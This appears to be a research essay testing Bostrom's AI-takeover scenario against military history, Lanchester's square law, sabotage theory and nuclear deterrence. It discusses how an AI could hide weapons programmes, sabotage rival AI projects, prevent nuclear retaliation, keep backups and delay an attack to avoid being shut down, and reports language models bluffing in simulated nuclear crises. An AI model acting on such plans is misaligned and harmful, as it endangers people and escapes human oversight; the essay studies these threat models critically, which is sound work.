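People remember these successes because they were unusually fast, so the examples may make speed look easier than it is. They also all predate robot factories and AI engineers, so they don't set a minimum time. They suggest that a determined state could cut the time for a major new weapon from eleven years to between two and four, and could assemble a small number of weapons from existing parts in a few weeks. Building a major new weapon in weeks would require the kind of production Bostrom expects from molecular manufacturing.

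Using existing products doesn't guarantee fast deployment. According to GAO, the Pentagon noted in its November 2025 reform plan that it had no fully funded process for delivering a "kill chain" within 24 months from products already on the market. A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to hitting it, so a weapon that is built quickly still needs sensors, communications and someone or something to choose targets.

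### What can stay hidden

Bostrom's AI tries to avoid the second test by preparing in secret. He points out that, unlike a human organization, it would have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to bribe, because all its parts could share its goals (p. 79). It could also design weapons, run simulations and plan an attack inside a computer that appeared to be doing something else.

That advantage ends when the AI needs workers, because the people it hires are not part of it. They talk, compare orders, get curious and sometimes go to the police. Their work also leaves traces, since factories use electricity and give off heat, trucks come and go, and suppliers notice when an unfamiliar firm orders ten thousand motors.

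Bostrom says that projects needing a lot of physical capital are easier to monitor than AI research, which he thought required only a personal computer (p. 84). He is discussing AI projects and not their weapons, but the same reasoning implies that the AI's weapons programme would be easier to find than its planning. It also implies that AI research is now easier to monitor, because the leading developers use thousands of specialized chips in very large data centres.

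Tests are particularly hard to hide if they involve explosions, long flights or radioactivity. An American aircraft picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb five days after the test. Secrecy can also attract attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

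Still, states have hidden large programmes. From the early 1970s the Soviet Union developed biological weapons behind Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned the programme's scale only after one of its directors defected in 1989. The United States first flew its F-117 stealth aircraft in 1981 and acknowledged it only in 1988, five years after it entered service.

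Both programmes had a state to protect them, with closed sites and severe penalties for talking. An AI would lack these protections, but it could copy Biopreparat's method of making weapons at sites with an innocent purpose. This works best for biological weapons, because the same equipment makes vaccines, and for drones, because many companies assemble them. A new missile would be much harder to explain away. Secrecy also slows conversion, since the quickest way to produce a weapon is usually to test and build in many places at once, and every extra site increases the chance of being caught.

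Discovery doesn't help unless somebody acts on it. Bostrom warns that officials might not understand the evidence, or that their leaders might ignore them (p. 85). He notes that even after the Manhattan Project reached full scale, Roosevelt still doubted that it would work.

### Sabotage by rivals

A rival can act before the leader has deployed any weapons. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that a powerful state unable to acquire a foreign superintelligence project might destroy it, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent (p. 84). In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) developed this possibility into a general theory of how states will behave, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

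Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state that sees a rival trying to gain sole possession of superintelligence. The rival could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps dominate everyone else. The threatened state therefore has a strong reason to stop the project, and it has many ways to try, from covertly degrading the AI's training to bombing the data centre. Knowing this, no state dares to seek sole possession. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this situation.

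In this argument, the rival attacks while the AI is still in training, before conversion has begun. This matters for the timing test because even a laboratory with a good plan for getting from superintelligence to weapons in three weeks might never get to use it.

History gives the theory mixed support. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. That case shows that leaders may consider a preventive attack and decide against it even when the target is weak.

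*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has the most useful list of objections. It considers the case of China trying to stop the United States and divides the argument into three claims.

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. (70 per cent likely)
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months. (60 per cent)
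- If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war. (60 per cent)

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 per cent chance that the whole argument holds. The numbers are one person's judgement, but they are useful for separating different objections, such as doubt that China would dare to attack and the belief that the attack would fail.

One objection is that there is no obvious moment to attack an AI project. A nuclear strike is a clear event, but an AI project grows through added chips and slightly larger training runs, none of which looks worth a war. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia is more cautious than it would be if nobody ever responded. A state could also show that it was serious by starting with cyberattacks and covert damage to power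 lines before it considered missiles.

Fear of escalation is a stronger objection. China might hesitate to bomb American soil for the same reason that other nuclear states have avoided direct wars. It might also believe it could catch up, perhaps by stealing the model. And the United States could move its work underground or divide it among many sites, though this would take time that a project with a short lead can't spare.

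A short lead makes sabotage more effective than the combined figure of 25 per cent suggests. If the leader is six months ahead, a six-month delay erases its lead, whether or not its government backs down afterwards. Only Delaney's first two claims have to hold for that, and their combined probability is 42 per cent. The leader could try to restore the gap by sabotaging the rival in return.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, accept that states might keep AI progress slow in this way but doubt that the situation would be stable. Rivals would need to be able to monitor and sabotage each other's projects. Both are probably possible while leading projects need many thousands of chips, but that may change. Projects would also need security that keeps out terrorists but still lets foreign governments in.

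The same agenda treats turning an advantage in AI into a decisive advantage over other countries as an open problem. It lists this as a separate challenge for an American national project, alongside keeping its lead and avoiding war.

The leader might try to prevent sabotage by promising not to dominate anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that preventive war becomes particularly plausible when a state can't make such a promise credible. The promise is hardest to believe when it matters most, because a state with overwhelming power could break it without much fear of punishment.

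Governments can also be wrong about who is ahead. In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was building a large lead in ICBMs, when it had hardly any of these missiles. A state might therefore sabotage a rival over a lead that doesn't exist, or ignore a real lead because an earlier alarm was false.

### Can the lead grow?

Bostrom's best reply is that leads don't have to shrink. He compares technological rivals to racing cyclists (p. 79). The leader shelters a close follower from the wind, but a rider who drops too far back loses that shelter and falls further behind. Similarly, a country too far behind to understand the leader's technology can't make much use of its secrets. China has long struggled to match the best foreign jet engines, even with examples to study, which suggests that he is right about some technologies.

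His simple model of an intelligence explosion (pp. 75–77) shows how quickly a gap could widen. An AI's capability doubles every 18 months up to the crossover, then grows faster and faster, reaching a thousand times its crossover level in just under 18 more months. If a rival follows the same curve six months later, the leader is about 1.26 times as capable as the rival when it reaches the crossover. It is about 260 times as capable by the time it has improved a thousandfold.

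Shulman (2011), then a researcher at what is now MIRI, argued that rivals a few months behind could be "many technological generations behind" until they had intelligence explosions of their own. A modest lead in time could therefore matter far more militarily than it did in the Cold War.

In the model, though, the rival is still six months behind. The gap in ability has become enormous, but the leader still has only six months to build anything before the rival reaches the same level. Its extra technological generations would exist only as designs, so it would sensibly skip most of them and build the best one it could finish in time.

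A wide gap in ability therefore helps mainly by reducing the deployment time, *T*. An AI that is 260 times as capable as its rival may know of a weapon that takes three weeks to deploy, while its rival can think only of ones that take three years. If no such weapon exists, designing better three-year weapons doesn't help it meet a six-month deadline. A large gap also makes copying harder, though perhaps not theft. Bostrom admits in a note that an AI could be especially easy to steal, because a thief can carry it on a portable memory device.

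The leader could also use its first months to disable competing projects, an option Bostrom mentions in the moderate-takeoff example (p. 83). This may not require a factory. A superintelligence could break into the follower's data centres and corrupt its training runs, extending a lead of six months to several years. That might be enough time to build a weapon that takes three years. Delaney describes a similar sequence, in which the leader interferes with its adversaries' AI before building up its industry and armed forces.

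This way of passing the timing test requires the least from factories and laboratories. It would leave the follower without a competitive AI, but the follower's army, navy and air force would be intact, and it would have good reason to believe it was under attack. The leader would then have to survive whatever those forces did during the years it spent building the new weapon.

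## Better weapons and plans against larger forces

A leader that deploys a new weapon in time will probably have only a few copies of it, while its opponents have armies of hundreds of thousands. It then has to win with better weapons, better plans or both. Bostrom attributes the plans to the strategizing superpower, which he says would let an AI "overcome intelligent opposition" (p. 94).

### What a better plan can and can't do

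Defeating an intelligent enemy in war requires predicting what it will do and making that choice a mistake. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) describe how a lead in planning might suddenly start to matter. They measure planning by its depth, which is the number of consecutive decisions whose consequences a planner can reliably follow. Some moves look good at first and turn out badly only several decisions later.

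Suppose a retreating army leaves a bridge standing, and a pursuer who crosses it finds four decisions later that its fuel trucks can't follow. A staff that looks only three decisions ahead won't see the trap. An AI that could set traps one decision beyond what its opponent can foresee could do so repeatedly, so looking slightly further ahead might have a very large effect.

This argument is conceptual and includes no wargame data. How far ahead a planner can plan also depends on how much it knows about the situation. If each prediction is right nine times in ten, a ten-step plan goes as predicted about 35 per cent of the time. A cleverer planner can do better if the errors come from bad reasoning, but if they come from not knowing where the enemy's reserves are, reconnaissance is needed.

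Chess gives a rough idea of how much matériel good planning is worth. Versions of the program Leela that start without a knight regularly beat grandmasters in fast games, and versions that start without their queen beat strong amateurs. People do much better against them when they have more time to think. Skill can evidently make up for a large material disadvantage, but chess suits planning unusually well because both players see the whole board and the pieces always move as intended.

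Plans can also save time, within limits. Foreign Policy in Focus' *When AI Kills* reports that an AI planning tool called DART managed logistics in the 1991 Gulf War and repaid three decades of Pentagon spending on AI. The build-up still took five months, because better loading schedules could not increase the ships' speed.

### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of numbers against quality in 1914. Two forces, with *A* and *B* fighters left, shoot at each other. Each fighter in the first force destroys enemies at a rate *a*, and each fighter in the second at a rate *b*:

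dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger product of effectiveness and squared numbers wins. Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. A force outnumbered three to one therefore needs nine times the individual effectiveness to fight to a draw, in which the two sides wipe each other out.

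Winning with most of the force intact takes a much larger advantage in effectiveness. A force outnumbered *n* to one must be n² / (1 − s²) times as effective as the enemy, fighter for fighter, to win with a fraction *s* of its fighters surviving.

| Outnumbered by | Effectiveness needed to be equal | Needed to win with 10% losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 4 times | 21 times |
| 3 to 1 | 9 times | 47 times |
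| 10 to 1 | 100 times | 526 times |

The law also shows how a plan can help a smaller force. Suppose 1,000 fighters face 3,000 but catch them in three separate groups of 1,000 and fight one group at a time. They then need to be only three times as effective as their opponents, instead of nine times. Lanchester used this reasoning to explain Nelson's plan to cut the enemy line at Trafalgar.

These results depend on strong assumptions. They assume that every fighter can see and hit every enemy, and moves on to a new target as soon as the old one is destroyed. They also assume that effectiveness never changes and that nobody hides, retreats, runs out of ammunition or gets reinforcements. If both sides fire blindly into an area, or meet only in single combat, a force's strength is proportional to its numbers, and a force outnumbered three to one needs only three times the effectiveness per fighter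 to match its enemy.

Lanchester's equations fit historical battles with mixed success. In 1954 the analyst J. H. Engel found that they matched American losses on Iwo Jima quite well, but he had no daily record of Japanese losses to check them against. Later researchers had daily figures for both sides in the Ardennes and at Kursk, and no simple version of the law fitted those figures well. The law is better for showing how fast the required quality rises than for predicting a battle.

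Armies have sometimes had weapons good enough to defeat much larger forces. At Omdurman in 1898, about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops with machine guns and artillery faced some 50,000 Mahdist fighters. The smaller force killed roughly 12,000 Mahdists and lost fewer than 50 men. But the Mahdists had charged across open ground in daylight, which was about the worst thing to do against machine guns.

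### Technology and mistakes in the 1991 Gulf War

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, uses the Gulf War to show that a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can be decisive. By his account, the American-led coalition barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery, yet it destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks in a 100-hour ground war while losing 31 of its own. He names guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights among the causes. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, because AI would do decades of military research in that time.

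The coalition already had its better weapons in large numbers, so the comparison leaves out the time it takes to turn a research lead into deployed weapons. The comparison also holds only if technology made the war so one-sided, and the military scholar Stephen Biddle disputes that it did.

The numbers in Aschenbrenner's version are questionable. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) counts 795,000 coalition troops and cites an American air-power survey that put the Iraqis at 200,000 to 220,000 on the eve of the ground attack. The coalition had the larger force overall, but in some of the most important battles the attackers had roughly equal numbers or were outnumbered.

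In the Battle of 73 Easting, three American cavalry troops with 68 armoured vehicles attacked a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard in a sandstorm. The Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire. Under the square law, these losses would make each American vehicle about 95 times as effective as an Iraqi one.

Better tanks do not seem to have been enough to cause this. The US Marines mostly had a 1960s model, the M60A1, without the thermal sights or modern armour of the Army's M1A1. They attacked Iraqi armoured divisions that fought back, yet Biddle notes that they lost fewer tanks than the Army. M1A1 units had also fought hundreds of mock battles at the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, and had almost always lost to skilled opponents simulating the Iraqis' best tank, the Soviet-made T-72.

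Biddle argues that advanced technology made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging than they would have been in earlier wars. The Republican Guard put its tanks on the surface behind piles of loose sand. The piles didn't stop incoming rounds, and on a flat desert they showed gunners with thermal sights exactly where to aim. A tank in a properly dug hole could have stayed hidden until the Americans were close.

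The Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force, though a one-word radio message would have been enough. After weeks of bombing, many crews had learned to stay out of their tanks, and some ran for the air-raid shelters when the first shells landed. So air power helped to win the battle even though it had destroyed few of those tanks beforehand.

Researchers had recorded 73 Easting in enough detail to simulate it on a computer. The base case used the real weapons, positions and movements, and included those two Iraqi mistakes. In other runs they corrected one or both mistakes, took away American technology or made the American formation worse.

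| Iraqi mistakes | American side | American vehicles lost, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | As in 1991 | 2 |
| No warning | As in 1991 | 5 |
| Poor positions | As in 1991 | About 2 |
| Neither | As in 1991 | Almost 50 |
| Poor positions | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Both | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Both | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| Both | 1991 weapons, strung-out formation | More than 25 |

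If the Iraqi defenders made either mistake, the Americans destroyed them with very few losses. When the Iraqis made neither, the Americans lost more than 70 per cent of their vehicles and destroyed about 30 Iraqi ones, instead of the 86 they destroyed in the base case. If those 86 were the whole Iraqi force, then by the square law one American vehicle was worth about 28 Iraqi ones in the base case and about one in the run without mistakes. Each side had the same weapons in both runs, so a weapon's effectiveness can't be fixed, although Lanchester's model assumes it is.

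The simulation favored the Iraqis by giving every crew American standards of gunnery, maintenance and coordination unless the researchers specified otherwise. The run without mistakes therefore represents an American-quality army with Iraqi equipment. The real Iraqi army would have needed much more than shovels and radios to fight that well. The US Army ran its own version with shallower tank positions, and its results were closer to those of the runs with one mistake left. All of these runs are also variations on a single desert battle.

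In one of several replies to Biddle's article, Daryl Press argued that superior technology and superior skill were each enough to produce the result. He pointed to Wadi al Batin, where the Iraqis fired at short range and, in his view, the M1's armour made it nearly invulnerable. Biddle (1997) answered in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* that at least 76 T-72s had scored no more than 11 hits there, but had knocked out four M1s. These figures point more to very poor Iraqi shooting than to invulnerable armour.

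The two men were partly answering different questions. Biddle asked why the coalition's losses, relative to the size of its force, were less than a tenth of Israel's in 1967. He didn't doubt that the coalition would have won anyway. Press asked why the war was so one-sided, which is closer to what matters for world domination. A state that could accept heavy losses might therefore win decisively with a technological lead even if Biddle is right. An AI with a few hundred irreplaceable weapons couldn't sustain many exchanges like the one in the run without mistakes.

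Biddle's account may help the case that a superintelligence could defeat larger forces, because human armies make many mistakes, and a superintelligence should be very good at finding them and would make fewer of its own. Its technological lead might also be much larger than the one in 1991, and we can learn little from simulations of thermal sights about weapons a century more advanced.

But the defences that made American technology less effective were cheap and old. A rival with a slightly less capable AI could ask it where to dig and which outposts had gone silent. Rochlin and Demchak also mention critics' warnings that after the first few days, both the air war and the ground war resembled structured training exercises. An army attacked by an AI may put up more resistance.

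A plan also depends on the troops who carry it out. Biddle doubts that even "virtuoso generalship" could have saved Iraqi crews who couldn't hit targets at close range from prepared positions. An AI advising a badly trained militia would face the same limit. Winning the battle also didn't bring control of Iraq, where Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

### Cortés and his allies

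The Spanish conquest of Mexico is a popular example of a small group defeating a much larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he held Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire of several million people. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo used this example, along with the conquest of Peru and Portuguese victories around the Indian Ocean, to argue that a modest advantage in technology and strategy can be enough to take over a large region.

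Cortés's soldiers had steel, horses and guns, but these weren't enough to win the war. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men. When he came back in 1521 to besiege and take the city, he had around 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, which the Aztecs had been fighting for generations.

Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés arrived. It killed a large part of Tenochtitlan's population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac, who had ruled for about eighty days. The disease also struck Cortés's allies, but most of the Spaniards were immune. Nobody knows how the siege would have gone without smallpox.

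Cortés's use of local allies arguably makes him a better comparison for Bostrom's AI. He was good at finding people who hated the Aztecs and getting them to fight for him, and an AI with the strategizing and social manipulation superpowers might similarly get governments to help it against their rivals. But those governments could stop cooperating once they saw that the AI might come to dominate them too, and they could have much more information about AI than Cortés's Tlaxcalan allies had about Spain.

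The Portuguese cases are a better test of technology, since disease gave the Portuguese no comparable help. In 1511 Afonso de Albuquerque captured the rich port of Malacca with little more than a thousand men, relying heavily on ships with cannon. He failed to take Aden two years later. Portugal came to dominate important ports and sea lanes, but it never controlled the large states inland.

Famous conquests are also a biased sample. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico in 1520, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and the same kinds of weapons. Four members of the expedition got back to Spanish territory. The conquests show that small forces sometimes beat enormous ones, but we can't tell how likely that is from the successes alone.

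### Why general-purpose technologies spread slowly through armies

In their paper *Engines of Power*, which first appeared in 2021, Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe give a reason to expect delay even when a technology is extremely important. They discuss general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which can improve almost every part of an economy. They argue that these technologies affect militaries broadly but late, and that many of the effects reach the armed forces indirectly, through a more productive civilian economy. The countries that gain most have a strong industrial base in the technology.

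Electricity is their main case, and factories show why its benefits took so long to arrive. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in the early 1920s electric motors supplied only a little over half of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners who simply replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. They had to rearrange their buildings around many small motors and train people to use them. Armies needed similar changes before they could get the full benefit of radio, electric fire control and other technologies that depended on the electrical industry.

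Ding and Dafoe expect AI to transform armed forces in this way. Many of the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed shared their concern about adoption. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Goldman and Grossman (2026) also call racing to deploy AI "the wrong race", and think advantage comes from collecting data, building models and getting them into military systems.

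The argument fits ordinary AI better than it fits superintelligence. Much of the delay with electricity came from people having to work out what it was good for. A superintelligence could work out its own uses, write the manuals and train the users. New equipment and buildings would still take time, but the forty years might shrink considerably.

A superintelligence might also avoid the problem by inventing one overwhelming weapon. Ordinary bombers dropped the first atomic bombs, and the United States didn't have to reorganize its whole army to use them. Ding and Dafoe's argument therefore counts most strongly against expecting AI to improve every tank, ship and headquarters at once. It applies much less to a single invention that works with the forces a state already has, if such an invention exists.

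### AI in wargames, planning and forecasting

Games provide the clearest evidence that AI can plan against an intelligent opponent. Stratego is a board wargame in which each player commands 40 pieces whose identities the other can't see. In 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported that their program, Ataraxos, had won 15 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful player in the game's history, with four draws and one loss. The program cost a few thousand dollars to train.

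Ataraxos learned Stratego by playing itself a huge number of times under fixed rules. Pruet and colleagues observe that AI has so far progressed more on problems with clear right and wrong answers, and Stratego is one of these because every game ends with a known result. A general can't practise for a war by fighting it many times beforehand. Stratego also gives both players equal armies, so the program's success shows that it uses an army better than its opponents do, but not how much smaller its army could be and still win.

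The US Air Force has tested software on something closer to staff work. In 2025 it began a series of experiments called DASH, in which software and officers drew up plans for the same simulated problems. In an early round the software produced ten plans within seconds, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three, but the general describing the results said that not all of the software's plans were workable. In a later round the Air Force judged 97 per cent of the best system's plans viable, against 48 per cent of the plans that officers made in about 19 minutes.

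That is a large improvement, and speed matters when the situation changes every few minutes. However, the Air Force rated the plans itself, and a plan rated viable can still fail against an enemy who is trying to wreck it.

In a 2026 study by Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival states in 21 simulated nuclear crises lasting 329 turns in total. The models tried to predict their opponents' moves and sometimes bluffed, announcing one intention and acting on another. At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. No people played, so the study doesn't show whether the models would have beaten experienced officers.

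Forecasting is another part of Bostrom's strategizing superpower. Pruet and colleagues write that AI can now forecast world events about as accurately as experts. Results in October 2025 from ForecastBench, a continuing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, were a little less favourable. People and models give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, and the test scores them by squared error, so lower is better and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, scored 0.081. On the institute's trend line, models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026.

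But predicting an enemy differs from predicting an election or an oil price, because a commander who suspects that an AI has predicted the plan can change it to make the prediction wrong. Both sides would also hide their troops and feed each other false information. An AI might cope with this better than people do, as Ataraxos copes with hidden pieces, but in Stratego the number of pieces and what each can do are known in advance.

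Wargame researchers could use handicaps, as in chess, to measure how far better planning can make up for smaller numbers. They could give the AI the same weapons as a team of experienced officers but only half as many, then a third, then a tenth, and see when it stopped winning. Under the square law, a force one-third the size of its opponent must be nine times as effective to match it. If the AI still won often with a third of the force, its planning would be providing that ninefold advantage.

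## Where nuclear forces appear in the early argument

A country that loses every battle can still destroy its enemy's cities if it has nuclear weapons. Good planning and better tanks are little protection against that, so anyone who claims that a superintelligence could conquer the world has to explain how it would deal with nuclear forces. Bostrom doesn't explain this in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, where he lists six cognitive superpowers and describes a takeover from start to finish without mentioning nuclear retaliation.

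He hadn't simply forgotten about nuclear weapons. He refers to them, or to deterrence and weapons more generally, in several other places.

| Pages | What Bostrom mentions | What he uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| 80–82 | Dates of the first atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles | Estimating how far rivals lag behind a leader |
| 84 | An "effective deterrent" in a country that hosts an AI project | Explaining when another state might not destroy the project |
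| 86 | The Reykjavík summit of 1986 and Reagan's planned missile shield | Showing how mistrust prevents collaboration |
| 87–88 | The American nuclear monopoly after 1945, a "vaguely analogous" case | Asking whether a dominant project would take over the world |
| 89 | A nation that can disarm all others by pressing a button | The same question |
| 97 | Hacking into existing weapons | Describing a takeover without new weapons |
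| 177–178 | A retaliatory strike against digital minds | Asking whether a later leader would attack |
| 180–181 | Two nuclear rivals who would both gain by disarming | Explaining why treaties are hard to verify |
| 249 | A "desperate strike" by a project that is losing the race | Describing the dangers of a race |

He doesn't use the word "nuclear" on page 84 or in the passages about hacked weapons, digital minds and the desperate strike, though a nuclear arsenal is the obvious example of an effective deterrent.

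Bostrom's table of technology races dates the first atomic bomb in ten countries. South Africa later dismantled its bombs, but the other nine countries, with Russia in place of the Soviet Union, still have theirs. He uses the dates to estimate lags between countries, but a reader could also use the table to count the arsenals a would-be world ruler has to overcome. A ruler who hacked into one country's missiles would still face eight other nuclear arsenals.

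On page 84, deterrence protects the leader from states that might want to destroy its AI project. But if fear of retaliation can stop those states from attacking the leader, it should also make the leader hesitate to attack them. He comes closer to this on page 249, where a country that is losing the race attacks its rival instead of waiting for defeat. He says the clash could be bloody if both are powerful states. But this happens before anybody has superintelligence. In the takeover scenario, once somebody has it, the other states' weapons play no part.

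The Reykjavík example is more relevant to conquest than Bostrom makes it. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was an attempt to counter a nuclear arsenal with technology that could shoot down missiles. Gorbachev wanted steep cuts in nuclear arms, but the talks stalled over the shield. Reagan offered to share it, but Gorbachev didn't believe him, because the Americans wouldn't share even their technology for milking cows. The shield was still a research programme, and the United States never built it. A government may therefore react to the loss of its deterrent years before it happens, which is a problem for a country or company with a technological lead that needs those years to build the technology.

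### The button

Bostrom brings up nuclear war when he discusses whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use that advantage. Cost is one thing that might deter it. Even during the American nuclear monopoly, he writes, the cost of conquering the world by nuclear war would have been "almost unthinkably large". He then imagines a nation so far ahead that it "could safely disarm all other nations at the press of a button", without hurting anyone and with almost no damage to infrastructure or the environment. A first strike would then be "a lot more tempting" (p. 89).

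That is surely right. He is asking whether a nation would be willing to disarm the others, so he can assume that it could. But because the example assumes that the button exists, it is no evidence that a superintelligence would ever have one. He himself calls the superiority in his example "almost magical".

The button would also have to do more than win a war, because it has to work on every country at once and its owner has to know that it worked. Bostrom's later discussion of treaties suggests how hard it would be to know that. He says two nuclear rivals might fail to disarm, even though both would be better off if they did, because each fears that the other will keep a secret nuclear capability (p. 181). They have this fear even though they can send inspectors to watch the stockpiles being destroyed. The button's owner would have no inspectors in place beforehand, and might learn about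 a missed warhead only when it exploded. Bostrom expects advanced AI to bring powerful new ways to inspect, but also new ways to hide things.

He then imagines an even greater superiority that lets the leader persuade most people in other countries to give up their weapons. This sounds more fantastic than the button, but it is more closely connected to his six superpowers. In his table, an AI with the social manipulation superpower can persuade states to adopt some course of action, but no entry covers disarming them. However, persuading most of a population might not be enough if a few leaders and officers control the missiles and don't care what the population thinks.

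### Could surprise prevent retaliation?

A sympathetic reader could say that nuclear retaliation is missing from the takeover scenario because nobody is left to carry it out. In the opening strike Bostrom describes, self-copying weapons that the AI has already spread around the world could all start producing nerve gas or "target-seeking mosquito-like robots" at a set time (p. 97). If this worked everywhere at once, launch crews would die before they could fire, and presidents would have no warning.

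Nuclear states have long prepared for attacks that kill their leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. In the 1980s the Soviet Union introduced Perimeter, a system for passing on the order to fire after a nuclear attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch.

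Neither arrangement clearly defeats Bostrom's strike. Perimeter looked for signs of nuclear explosions, and nerve gas produces none. Submarine crews are harder to reach because they spend weeks sealed underwater and make their own oxygen, but microscopic weapons could have got on board while the submarine was in port. The weapons would then have to stay hidden through the patrol and kill the crew at the right moment. That is a demanding requirement for a technology nobody has invented, though not obviously more demanding than the rest of the scenario.

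Even a surviving submarine crew might not hurt the AI much. The commander would try to make radio contact, hear nothing, and open a letter of instructions written without a hostile AI in mind. Firing at the country's usual enemy would harm the AI only if the AI depended on something there. Deterrence requires knowing whom to punish, and the victims of a hidden AI would have very little evidence of who attacked them.

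A state could not attack like this without major changes. It would have to spare its own population, so its weapon would have to affect only other countries' people or stop at a border. Many people would know about the plan beforehand, and any of them could reveal it. Afterwards, every surviving submarine commander would know or guess who was responsible and already have that country's cities on a target list. If the attack missed even one crew, the state could lose dozens of cities, while an AI might never suffer for missing a few.

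### Could an AI ignore retaliation?

Another explanation is that the threat of retaliation doesn't deter an AI the way it deters a government. Bostrom gives two reasons to think so, though neither appears in the takeover scenario.

One is that an AI may like gambles that people refuse. He observes that a person typically won't bet everything on an even chance of doubling it, and that a state won't risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of a tenfold expansion (p. 88). On average, neither gamble gains or loses anything:

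0.5 × 2 = 1 and 0.1 × 10 = 1

People and governments refuse the gamble because losing everything would harm them more than doubling what they have would benefit them. An AI that valued each extra unit of resources as much as the last would be indifferent between accepting and refusing, and would accept if the chance of a tenfold expansion rose to 11 per cent.

An AI that accepts fair gambles still prefers better ones. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it attacks now, because nuclear forces might destroy the machines it needs. If it waited a year, it would have a 95 per cent chance, but with a 10 per cent risk that somebody would find it and shut it down in the meantime. Its overall chance of winning by waiting is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent, so nuclear forces would give it a reason to delay even though it is not averse to risk.

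Bostrom's other reason is that digital minds can have backups (pp. 177–178). He is discussing a world where superintelligence already exists in several places and a further breakthrough puts one power ahead. A defender's ability to kill nine-tenths of the attacker's population, he writes, "would scarcely offer much deterrence" if the dead could be restored immediately from stored copies. Digital minds might also tolerate the loss of their infrastructure, since they could rebuild it and might be planning millions of years ahead.

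The button and the backups weaken deterrence in different ways. Let *G* be what the attacker would gain by winning, *q* the chance that retaliation gets through, and *L* the loss it would then cause. In the simplest model, the attacker is deterred if

q × L > G

The button makes *q* zero, because nobody can retaliate. Backups don't change *q*, but they make *L* small, because the attacker can undo most of the damage. The argument from backups is more useful to someone who doubts that a disarming strike would work, since it doesn't rely on one. It still requires *L* to be small, which depends on when the AI attacks.

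### What an early AI would lose

An AI could easily save its data from nuclear retaliation by storing copies of itself in many places. Suppose it has 50 copies, each with a 90 per cent chance of being destroyed. If each copy's fate is independent of the others', the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5 per cent.

A copy of an AI on a disk can't do anything until it runs on a computer, which needs electricity. A server with eight leading AI chips uses roughly 10 to 15 kilowatts, so in a sunny place one or two tennis courts of solar panels could run it around the clock with enough batteries. An AI that could run on one server might survive a nuclear war with little difficulty. If it needed ten thousand servers, it would need 100 to 150 megawatts, which means a power station and people or machines to maintain it.

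The chips would also wear out. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. If a war destroyed that industry, the AI would have to rely on the chips it already had. If 10 per cent of them failed each year, a rate made up for illustration, half would be gone in less than seven years. A superintelligence could probably design chips that were simpler to make, but it would still need a factory.

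Human labour is the hardest thing for an AI to replace. People run the power stations, mine the copper and repair the cables. After a nuclear war, survivors would have more urgent things to do, and they would be unlikely to want to help if they knew an AI had started it. The strike Bostrom describes creates the same problem even without retaliation, because it kills everyone who keeps the electricity on. An AI that attacked before it had machines to do this work might lose most of its power supply within days or weeks.

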